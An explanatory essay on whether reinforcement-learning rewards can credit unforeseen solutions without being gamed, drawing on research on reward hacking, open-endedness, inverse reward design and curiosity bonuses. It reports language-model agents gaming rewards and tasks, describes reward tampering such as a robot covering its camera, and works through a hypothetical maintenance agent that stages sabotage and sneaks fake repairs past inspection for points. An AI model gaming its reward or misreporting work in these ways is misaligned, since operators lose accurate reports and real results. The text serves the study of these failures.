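# Rewarding solutions to unanticipated problems: can reward functions pay for novelty without being gamed?

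## What would it mean to reward a solution to a problem nobody foresaw?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a factory or a computer terminal. After each action, the reward function calculates the reward from what has happened. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which training adjusts so that actions that lead to higher reward become more likely.

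"Good results" here means a high total reward over time, which researchers call the return. For an episode with a natural end, such as one game or one working shift, the return is the sum of the rewards, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step. For tasks without an end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite. Because training works on the total, an action that brings no immediate reward can still become a habit if it leads to reward later, but an action that never leads to reward does not become one, even if it is useful to the people nearby.

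A designer who uses a reward function specifies what to achieve and leaves open how. To train a robot to leave a maze, the designer can subtract one point for every step before the exit, and training finds the route. But the designer can score only the outcomes that came to mind. An open-ended reward would also credit valuable results that its designer did not foresee. It is unsettled whether anyone can build such a reward without also rewarding tricks, noise and problems the agent creates itself.

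Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to accept or reject it. Even when a goal meets these requirements, the hypothesis implies only that a suitable reward function exists. Writing that function down is a separate problem with its own formal theory.

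### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The agent usually receives a proxy reward, a stand-in that is easier to compute. The best-known case of a proxy differing from the intended objective is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing skill and used it as the reward. Their agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a wide circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and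 more than anyone can score by completing the course in the normal way.

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that damage it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a solution that is literally valid but defeats the designer's intent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of a reward or a measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider class of behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. Reward tampering occurs when the agent acts on the reward process itself, or on the information that feeds it. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess in view might cover its camera.

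A miniature version of the boat race shows that useful and useless behavior can earn reward at the same rate. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test worlds that keep two scores. The agent receives the reward function, while the performance function, which represents the intended objective, is hidden from it. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of them with arrows pointing clockwise. Under the rules given in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction. A full lap nets 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves. Stepping onto an arrow square and back off it nets 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves. Both earn half a point per move, but the hidden score, which counts net progress around the track, stays at zero for an agent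 that only steps back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt these worlds as text and trained language models on the visible reward. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended up shuffling on one square, though the researchers had to stop the larger run early because of cost. Their visible reward settled at about 22 and their hidden score near zero, while steady laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task and had a hidden score of 48. Its visible reward was 24, so the reward used for training barely distinguished nearly perfect driving from going nowhere.

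Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. The models found the shuffle immediately, training reinforced it, and they never tried a full lap. Any reward meant to encourage invention faces this problem, because training can strengthen only behavior that the agent tries. Gaming also occurs beyond toy worlds and in larger models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which most gamed more often as the tasks got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the gaming but did not end it.

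### Solutions, problems and exploits

The lagoon surprised the people who trained the boat, but surprise alone is no fault. In reinforcement learning it is often the point.

AlphaGo, the Go program with which DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlphaGo won with moves that human professionals would rarely choose, and that human players have since improved by studying its play. Its moves were an unforeseen solution to a stated problem. The reward was for winning, which was also the intended objective, so nobody had to foresee the moves to reward them correctly.

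An unforeseen exploit also raises the reward by a route that nobody expected, but without achieving the intended objective. It may not be possible to tell an exploit from a solution by observing the behaviour alone. Amodei and colleagues recall an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, was set to design a circuit that keeps time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Whether this is a solution or an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted the circuit to keep time after the computer is switched off, which cannot be determined from measurements taken next to the computer.

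A reward function has no entry for a solution to an unforeseen problem, so it returns zero. Amodei and colleagues discuss the harmful counterpart of this case, which they call side effects. If a robot's reward covers only moving a box across a room, the robot loses nothing by knocking over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the room holds many other things that can break. Improvements are ignored in the same way, so the robot also gains nothing by catching a vase that is about to fall.

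An ordinary task reward is given for reaching a goal the designer specified, so an agent can get it through unforeseen solutions and many unforeseen exploits, but not for solving unforeseen problems.

### An invented example: the maintenance agent

Suppose an agent looks after the cooling and power equipment in a data centre. The operator's reward function gives 10 points for fixing any of three listed faults: a dead fan, a clogged air filter or a tripped breaker. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent has three possible actions.

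- **Act A:** it replaces a dead fan, which is on the list.
- **Act B:** it notices damp under a rack, traces it to a coolant leak that is not on the list, and seals the leak.
- **Act C:** it loosens a sound pipe and then tightens it again.

A good open-ended reward ranks B above A and A above C. The leak in B could have ruined a row of servers, the fan in A was a routine job, and the agent caused the problem with the pipe in C.

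| | Worth to the operator | Hours of work | Listed reward | With a 15-point bonus for any new repair | Points per hour with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replaces the fan | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B: finds and seals the leak | 40 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| C: loosens and tightens a pipe | −2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The listed reward gives B no points. In practice it discourages B, because five hours spent replacing dead fans would have earned 25 points. As long as there are fans to replace, training moves the policy towards walking past the damp patch.

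The obvious remedy, a bonus for new repairs, would reward C as much as B. Suppose the agent earns 15 points the first time it repairs any component that is not on the list. B and C then each earn 15 points, more than A. But C takes an hour and B takes five, so C earns the most points per hour, followed by A and then B, which is the wrong order. Real leaks are also rare, while an agent that causes its own could collect the bonus once at each pipe joint, for 4,500 points in a building with 300 joints.

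Changing the size of the bonus does not help. B and C both earn the bonus, *b*, and A earns 10, so ranking B above A requires *b* to be more than 10, while ranking C below A requires it to be less than 10. The repair log records both acts the same way, as an unlisted component repaired and a pipe now tight. They differ in what would have happened without the agent, since the leak in B would have continued but the sound pipe in C would have stayed sound.

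Act C is a manufactured problem, which a system creates or lets arise to collect the reward for solving it. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this pattern in their example of a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for cleaning up messes, "may intentionally create work". The operator could penalize loosening pipes, which would deal with C as described, but not with an agent that overtightens a valve or skips an inspection until a worn seal gives way. Like a list of faults, a list of forbidden tricks covers only those the operator anticipated.

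### Novelty and usefulness

The bonus fails because it measures only newness, which is separate from worth. Intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own experience, such as how much an event surprised it, have the same problem. A more careful definition of newness might track worth more closely, and the most widely discussed one is the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues.

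Their definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers, and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better they can predict any given later artifact.

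Each condition rules out cases that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable, but once a viewer has gradually worked out how the static is distributed, there is nothing new to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels keeps surprising the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as an example that meets both conditions. A student elsewhere who reads its papers in order keeps finding results they could not have guessed, and each result is easier to follow because they have read the earlier papers.

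Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or for a far more knowledgeable intelligence, which finds nothing new in it. The observer also decides which features are worth predicting, and this choice is the only part of the definition that allows for interest or value.

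That is not enough to separate B from C. Suppose the maintenance agent's sabotage grows more intricate every month, with each scheme building on the last. An engineer who reads the logs could find the schemes ever harder to foresee, but also easier to understand in light of earlier ones. The agent would then be open-ended to that engineer, but the data centre would be no better off. Hughes and colleagues treat it as an open problem how to direct such a system towards useful results while keeping it open-ended. They warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules.

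In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) define open-endedness in terms of reward. Their main objection to defining it by novelty and learnability is that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring anything that improves its performance. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions whose average payoffs it does not know. For each level of expected reward, they consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching levels of reward for which this minimum grows in proportion to time.

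Eight buttons with fixed payoffs show the difference. An agent can press one button and learn that button's payoff to endless decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But identifying the best button takes at most three bits, so nearly all of that information is useless for earning more. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the standard bandit problems fail their test, and construct one that passes. In it, each action switches on a finite selection from an endless supply of components. The components' values are unknown and on average negative, so there is always another one worth learning about.

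This is more precise because it counts only information that increases reward, but it takes the reward function as given. If the reward depends only on the operator's list of three faults, everything the maintenance agent learns in tracing the coolant leak has no value.

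## Why can such a reward not simply be written down?

The operator of the data centre could respond to the missed coolant leak by writing a longer reward function that lists more faults and adds a general clause for anything else worth fixing. This approach faces four obstacles. First, a reward that leaves something out almost always ranks some bad behaviour above some good behaviour. Second, a written reward carries information only about the situations its designer had in mind. Third, whether something is new depends on what has happened before and on who is judging. Fourth, a complete reward would need information that nobody has. The third obstacle can largely be handled by keeping records, but the lack of information is much harder to overcome.

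### Leaving things out

Every practical reward omits something, so it matters whether an incomplete proxy can still be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal test. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

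Moving from π to π′ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If the two rewards don't rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Some omissions pass the test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the reward never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If it earns a point only for the attic, the reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. The operator's list of faults fails badly, since the missing leak was worth 40 points and a dead fan only 10. Nobody can check a list against this rule in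 advance if the missing items are ones nobody has thought of.

The house robot either cleans a room or does not, but most learning systems choose their actions with adjustable probabilities, which makes the test for unhackability much harder to pass. Suppose the maintenance agent makes one choice per shift between act A (replacing a fan, worth 10), act B (sealing a leak, worth 40) and act C (loosening and tightening a sound pipe, worth −2). The proxy gives 10 points for B and nothing for A or C. If the agent must choose one act with certainty, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair, because the proxy gives A and C the same score but never scores a worse act above a better one.

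If the agent can choose at random, it might do B on 10% of shifts and C on the other 90%. This policy earns 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on the proxy, more than the zero for always doing A. But its true worth is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−2) = 2.2 points, far below the 10 for always doing A.

Giving some points for A solves the problem only if the number is exactly right. A's true worth is two-sevenths of the way from C's to B's (12 points out of 42), so the proxy has to place A at the same fraction, about 2.86 points. If the operator chooses 5 instead, a policy that does B on 40% of shifts and C on 60% scores lower than A on the proxy, at 4 points, even though its true worth of 14.8 is higher than A's. The exact value removes all such reversals, but it makes the proxy just the true reward on another scale, and the operator needs to know the true worth of all three acts to calculate that value.

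Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result, because both sets contain open sets.

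For a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. The three pure choices above are an example.

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, mainly because it counts complicated behaviour that is very valuable but scores badly on the proxy. They consider this less worrying because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. That is a fair reason to discount the result if a designer only wants to prevent damage, but a poor one if the designer wants an open-ended reward, which is meant to reward valuable behaviour that the proxy scores badly.

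*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. That is a useful guarantee against harm, but an agent that walks past every leak, as the reference policy did, would satisfy it.

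### Rewards written for familiar situations

The operator wrote the list of faults with certain working days in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about such days instead of as a definition of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they are designing for:

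P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of an agent trained on the proxy in that environment),

where β stands for how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate true reward, given the proxy that the designer wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a test world called Lavaland, a grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer's map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the reward favours dirt. The robot is then tested on a map that is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. A robot that takes the reward literally often drives through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design can work out that any value for lava, good or bad, would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's map, so the written reward gives no information about lava. It then samples candidate rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case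 score across them, which usually avoids the lava. This worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It worked less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that had only learned to recognise dirt, grass and the target.

The robot avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, and would avoid unfamiliar treasure for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The choice of reference point makes this bias towards the familiar even stronger. Planning for the worst case needs a reference point for measuring gains and losses, and the best of the three that the researchers compared was the average of what the robot would have encountered on the designer's map. When the robot is uncertain, it therefore tries to make its new surroundings look as much like the old ones as possible.

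Suppose the maintenance agent notices the damp patch. It is sure that replacing a fan is worth 10, but its candidate rewards for sealing the leak are −20 (perhaps someone is draining the pipe on purpose), 20 and 60. If the agent plans for the worst case, it compares 10 with −20 and replaces the fan. If it averaged the candidates instead, it would compare 10 with 20 and seal the leak. But the operator's list contains no evidence about leaks, so that average comes entirely from the agent's prior, its assumptions before it saw the list. With candidates of −50, 10 and 40, the average would be zero and the agent would replace the fan.

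*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only a prior over the candidate rewards that is feasible to compute with. Someone still has to decide what unseen things are likely to be worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for the agent to ask the designer. The agent could then handle the leak and the pot of gold correctly, but it would have to ask a person about each new kind of thing.

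### Does novelty fit in a reward function?

Most theory in the field assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Novelty does not fit this form because it depends on what the agent has encountered before. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a standard novelty bonus as 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the observation has already occurred in the agent's history. The first sight of a particular pipe joint earns 1 point, the second 0.71 and the third 0.58, although the joint has not changed. Designers also have to decide which part of the history counts. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever experienced, from episodic ones, which start afresh in every episode. A corridor visited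 only in earlier episodes is therefore new under an episodic bonus but not under a global one.

Such a reward is difficult to learn from if the agent sees only the joint, because the reward appears to drift for no reason. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) solve this in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* by letting the agent observe the visit counts as well. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent sees, although the agent has to handle a larger set of states. They report better exploration in mazes, 3D navigation and procedurally generated worlds. So a reward can in principle depend on history, as long as that history is the agent's own. But what is new to the operator depends on what the operator already knows, which the agent's visit counts do not record.

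Researchers also debate the wider question of whether every goal can be expressed as a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward function. For example, a designer might have two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and accept any policy that presses a different colour in each room. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both optimal, then both buttons must be equally good in each room, which makes red-then-red and blue-then-blue optimal too. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no Markov reward.

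They also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so the designer may need to know in advance exactly which environment the agent will face.

Allowing the reward to remember removes much of the difficulty. Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's preferences between possible histories, meaning complete records of what happened. If the preferences satisfy four classical conditions of rationality, then there is a utility u for each history, and the reward for an event t after a history h can be defined as

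r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Only a Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which restricts how preferences may depend on what came earlier. The two-room task violates this condition, but adding suitable information to the state fixes this. Bowling and colleagues also allow histories to consist of the designer's observations, so in principle a reward could track what is new to the operator.

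Some goals violate the four basic conditions, and a longer memory does not help with those. The first condition, completeness, requires that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rules out treating values such as happiness and justice as incomparable. They suggest that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals, including open-ended ones. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives biological replication as an example of a "goal" for which no single number has an optimum.

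Groups can also have preferences that no reward fits. Say three engineers judge three unfamiliar cooling designs. One ranks them X, Y, Z; another Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains, the differences between numerical scores around such a loop always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. This problem is likely to be more common with open-ended rewards than with ordinary ones, because people have had less time to agree on how to judge new things.

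However, the formula for r requires a utility for every possible history, including those that contain a coolant leak, a new kind of fault or an invention that nobody has imagined. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. If the operator does not yet have a preference about something, a reward for it has no meaning.

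### Missing information

A designer who cannot write down the reward can try training a reward model instead. People label examples as good or bad, and the model learns from those labels to score everything else. The labels must then capture what the designer could not write down.

If the operator's engineers label 5,000 repairs as good or bad, the reward model gets at most 5,000 bits of information about what they want. The agent then makes a million attempts and receives a score for each. From each score it learns a little more about what the reward model rates highly, and training reinforces highly rated repairs whether or not the rating is right. The scores are mostly right for repairs similar to the labelled examples, but for less similar ones the reward model has to extrapolate. If it overrates some odd kind of repair, the agent has a million chances to discover that. Longer training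 gives the agent more scores without adding any labels.

Engineers can uncover edge cases by retraining the reward model on the agent's latest solutions, but someone still has to judge whether each one is a trick or an invention, and the most novel cases may have no settled answer. Using a reward model that represents uncertainty, as in inverse reward design, again raises the question of which prior to choose.

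Some of the information such a reward would need never reaches the reward process. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. In practice they are the same, since either applies only when someone detects the lie. Likewise, a bonus for fixing real leaks in practice rewards any repair that looks real to whoever examines it.

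It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it, so a few labels may help a lot. For example, it can take years to find the factors of a large number, but only a moment to multiply them and confirm the answer. Easy checking helps most when everyone agrees on what counts as success, and less with the maintenance agent, whose real and staged repairs look alike once finished.

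Real optimisers also try only a limited number of things, and a flaw in the reward does no harm if training never comes near it. The missing information is sometimes easy to get, too. Anyone who watched the burning boat in CoastRunners for ten seconds could have told the designers that it was not racing, but the score did not include that judgement. Many present-day failures may be of this kind. If so, better communication between people, agents and verifiers, such as a right for agents to appeal against faulty tasks, could achieve a lot before the deeper limit is reached. But that limit gets closer as agents get better at searching.

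Finally, a reward that can be gamed still works if gaming it earns less than honest work. The bonus for new repairs failed because real and staged ones earned the same. Suppose the operator now offers 40 points for an unlisted repair that passes inspection, and the inspection passes all genuine repairs but only 10% of staged ones. Sealing the leak takes five hours and earns 8 points an hour. Replacing a fan still earns 5. Staging a repair takes one hour and earns 40 points one time in ten, for an average of 4 points an hour. The three options now rank in the right order, with staging last.

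This leaves little room for error in either direction. If the agent learns which fakes get through and the inspection catches only 80% of them, staging a repair earns 8 points an hour, as much as sealing a real leak. If the inspectors become suspicious and reject 40% of genuine repairs, sealing the leak earns 4.8 points an hour, and the agent goes back to replacing fans.

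## Can novelty or surprise itself be the reward?

The rewards considered so far all describe, at least roughly, what the designer values. A more radical option is to reward whatever is new instead, and rely on useful things turning up along the way. The bonus for new repairs did badly in the data centre, but on some problems rewarding novelty works better than rewarding the goal.

### Novelty search

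In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that rewarding a search for getting closer to its objective can keep it from reaching that objective. Such a score rewards only steps that reduce the distance to the goal, but the route may have to begin with steps that increase it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. A search scored on moving the fingers apart would keep pulling, although the way out is to push them together first. They call such problems "deceptive" and use "stepping stones" for the intermediate results on the way to a solution. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the more ambitious the goal, the less such a score reveals about how to reach it.

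Their remedy, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the score. It runs inside an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. Each new candidate goes through four steps:

1. The algorithm runs the candidate and records a short description of its behaviour, such as the point where a robot stopped.
2. It finds the *k* most similar descriptions among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
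3. It calculates the novelty score, which is the mean distance to those neighbours: ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate joins the archive.

Suppose a robot stops at the point (4, 4) on a floor plan, *k* is 3, and the nearest recorded stopping points are (4, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 0). Lehman and Stanley used squared distances for their mazes. The squared distances here are 4, 9 and 17, so the robot scores their average, 30 / 3 = 10. A robot that stops one unit from three recorded points scores only 1. Once enough robots have stopped near (4, 4), stopping there also scores little, and the search shifts to other places.

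Lehman and Stanley tested the method by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They selected the networks by how close to the goal the robot finished, by how novel its stopping point was, or at random.

| Networks selected by | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved | Harder maze solved with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
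| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random. Even in the easier maze, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 trials on average, while rewarding novelty took about 18,000. A simulated two-legged robot walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds when the researchers rewarded novelty, and 2.9 metres when they rewarded distance.

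The open-maze result shows how much the walls had contributed. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of new places to stop unless it learns to steer around obstacles. With two walls gone, it can wander into empty space, where every slightly different direction leads to a new stopping point. Most real workplaces are more like the open maze, because a maintenance agent has endless ways of doing something slightly different and useless.

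The maze was also a problem that the designers had posed themselves. Novelty search ignored the goal when scoring robots, but Lehman and Stanley still used a test written in advance to check whether each robot had reached the goal, so that they knew when to stop. Without that test, the search would go on rewarding robots for stopping in slightly different places, which they admit would not impress a human observer.

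### Adding a test of usefulness

Quality-diversity methods build such a test into the search. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known method, MAP-Elites, in full. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features define a grid in which, for example, one cell is for tall, light robots and another is for short, heavy ones.

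The algorithm first places random designs in the grid, keeping the fastest in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes a changed copy of its design, and measures the copy's speed and features to find the cell where it belongs. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy goes in. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, describe the result as the best solution in each behavioural niche. A slow robot of an unusual shape survives because it competes only with others of that shape, and its descendants may be fast in another cell. Mouret and Clune report that this often finds a better overall solution than searching for the best one directly, although they call their data preliminary.

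This avoids deception while rewarding quality, but it needs a performance measure that is valid in every cell. Suppose the operator of the data centre sorts repairs by component and hours of work, and measures performance from the repair log. Loosening and tightening a sound pipe would then score highest in the cell for one-hour pipe repairs. Sealing the real leak takes five hours, so it belongs to a different cell and never competes with the fake repair.

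### Bonuses for visits and for surprise

Novelty search scores a whole trial at the end. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, designers usually add a bonus at every step instead. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) writes the total reward as r = e + β × i, where e comes from the environment, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. The bonus is usually there to help an agent find a task reward that random actions would almost never reach.

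The simplest is the visit-count bonus already described, which shrinks as 1/√N as the number of visits, N, grows. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain that an agent's statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus stays proportional to that uncertainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that, in a test world with four possible observations, the total bonus grows without limit the longer the agent runs, but the average per step falls to zero whatever the agent does. If an agent divides 10,000 steps equally among the four observations, it collects about 394 points, or 0.04 per step.

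Plain counts are useless for a video game, where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixel. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If ρ is the screen's probability before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability after, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%, and seeing it once raises that to 3%. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 2, so the screen is still fairly new. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is a tenth as large. A screen that the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

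The standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer crosses rooms full of traps and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

The other main bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts what it will observe after its next action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual observation. As the model learns to predict familiar events, the bonus for them shrinks.

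In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, without giving them the score or a signal that a game had ended. One version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers suggest that designers build games so that exploring leads to progress, which makes games a favourable test for curiosity.

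Some of the successes were partly luck. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* (2018) describes a curious agent that bowled better than agents trained on the score, probably because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after each strike. In *Pong*, the same kind of bonus favoured long rallies, so the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it.

### The noisy television

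An agent rewarded for its forward model's squared prediction error can keep earning a bonus from pure noise, however long it trains. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent earns 0.25 at every viewing. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the model's error about the average outcome. Learning removes only the second part, so the bonus disappears only where the variance is zero, as in a corridor that never changes.

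The same holds if the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the agent's expected reward equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. A television that jumps among 32 equally likely channels gives the agent log₂ 32 = 5 bits per jump, for ever. Orderly outcomes can also produce bonuses this large if the model is weak or lacks the relevant information.

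Researchers have known about this trap since 1991, but usually as a thought experiment, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Burda and colleagues built it in a nine-room maze. Their agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching the goal. With only that reward, it never found the goal. When they added a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

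The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel, so the agent controlled when the surprises came but not what they were. Learning slowed drastically, but with long enough training the agents sometimes still reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they built the maze to show it.

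One of the two versions the researchers tested makes its predictions from features that help identify the agent's last action. These features should leave out static that has nothing to do with the agent. But when the agent uses the remote control to change the channel, the picture helps identify that action, so the features include the noise. The agent then creates the surprises that earn it reward, which is a simple case of a manufactured problem.

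Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) soon found the trap in a game too. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, they ran *Montezuma's Revenge* with a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it through the door. An agent with a forward-model bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored 400, while the same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without any bonus.

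Their solution, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent has to predict. A "target" network with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The same observation always produces the same numbers, so nothing the second network has to predict is random. Its error is high mainly for observations unlike those it has trained on. RND scored 8,152, above the human average of 4,753, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

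RND found no positive reward in *Pitfall!*, another game with very rare rewards. Passing the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* requires the agent to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and the bonus for doing so was too small and too distant for the agent to learn this. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that these dangerous moments stayed novel because the agent rarely experienced them.

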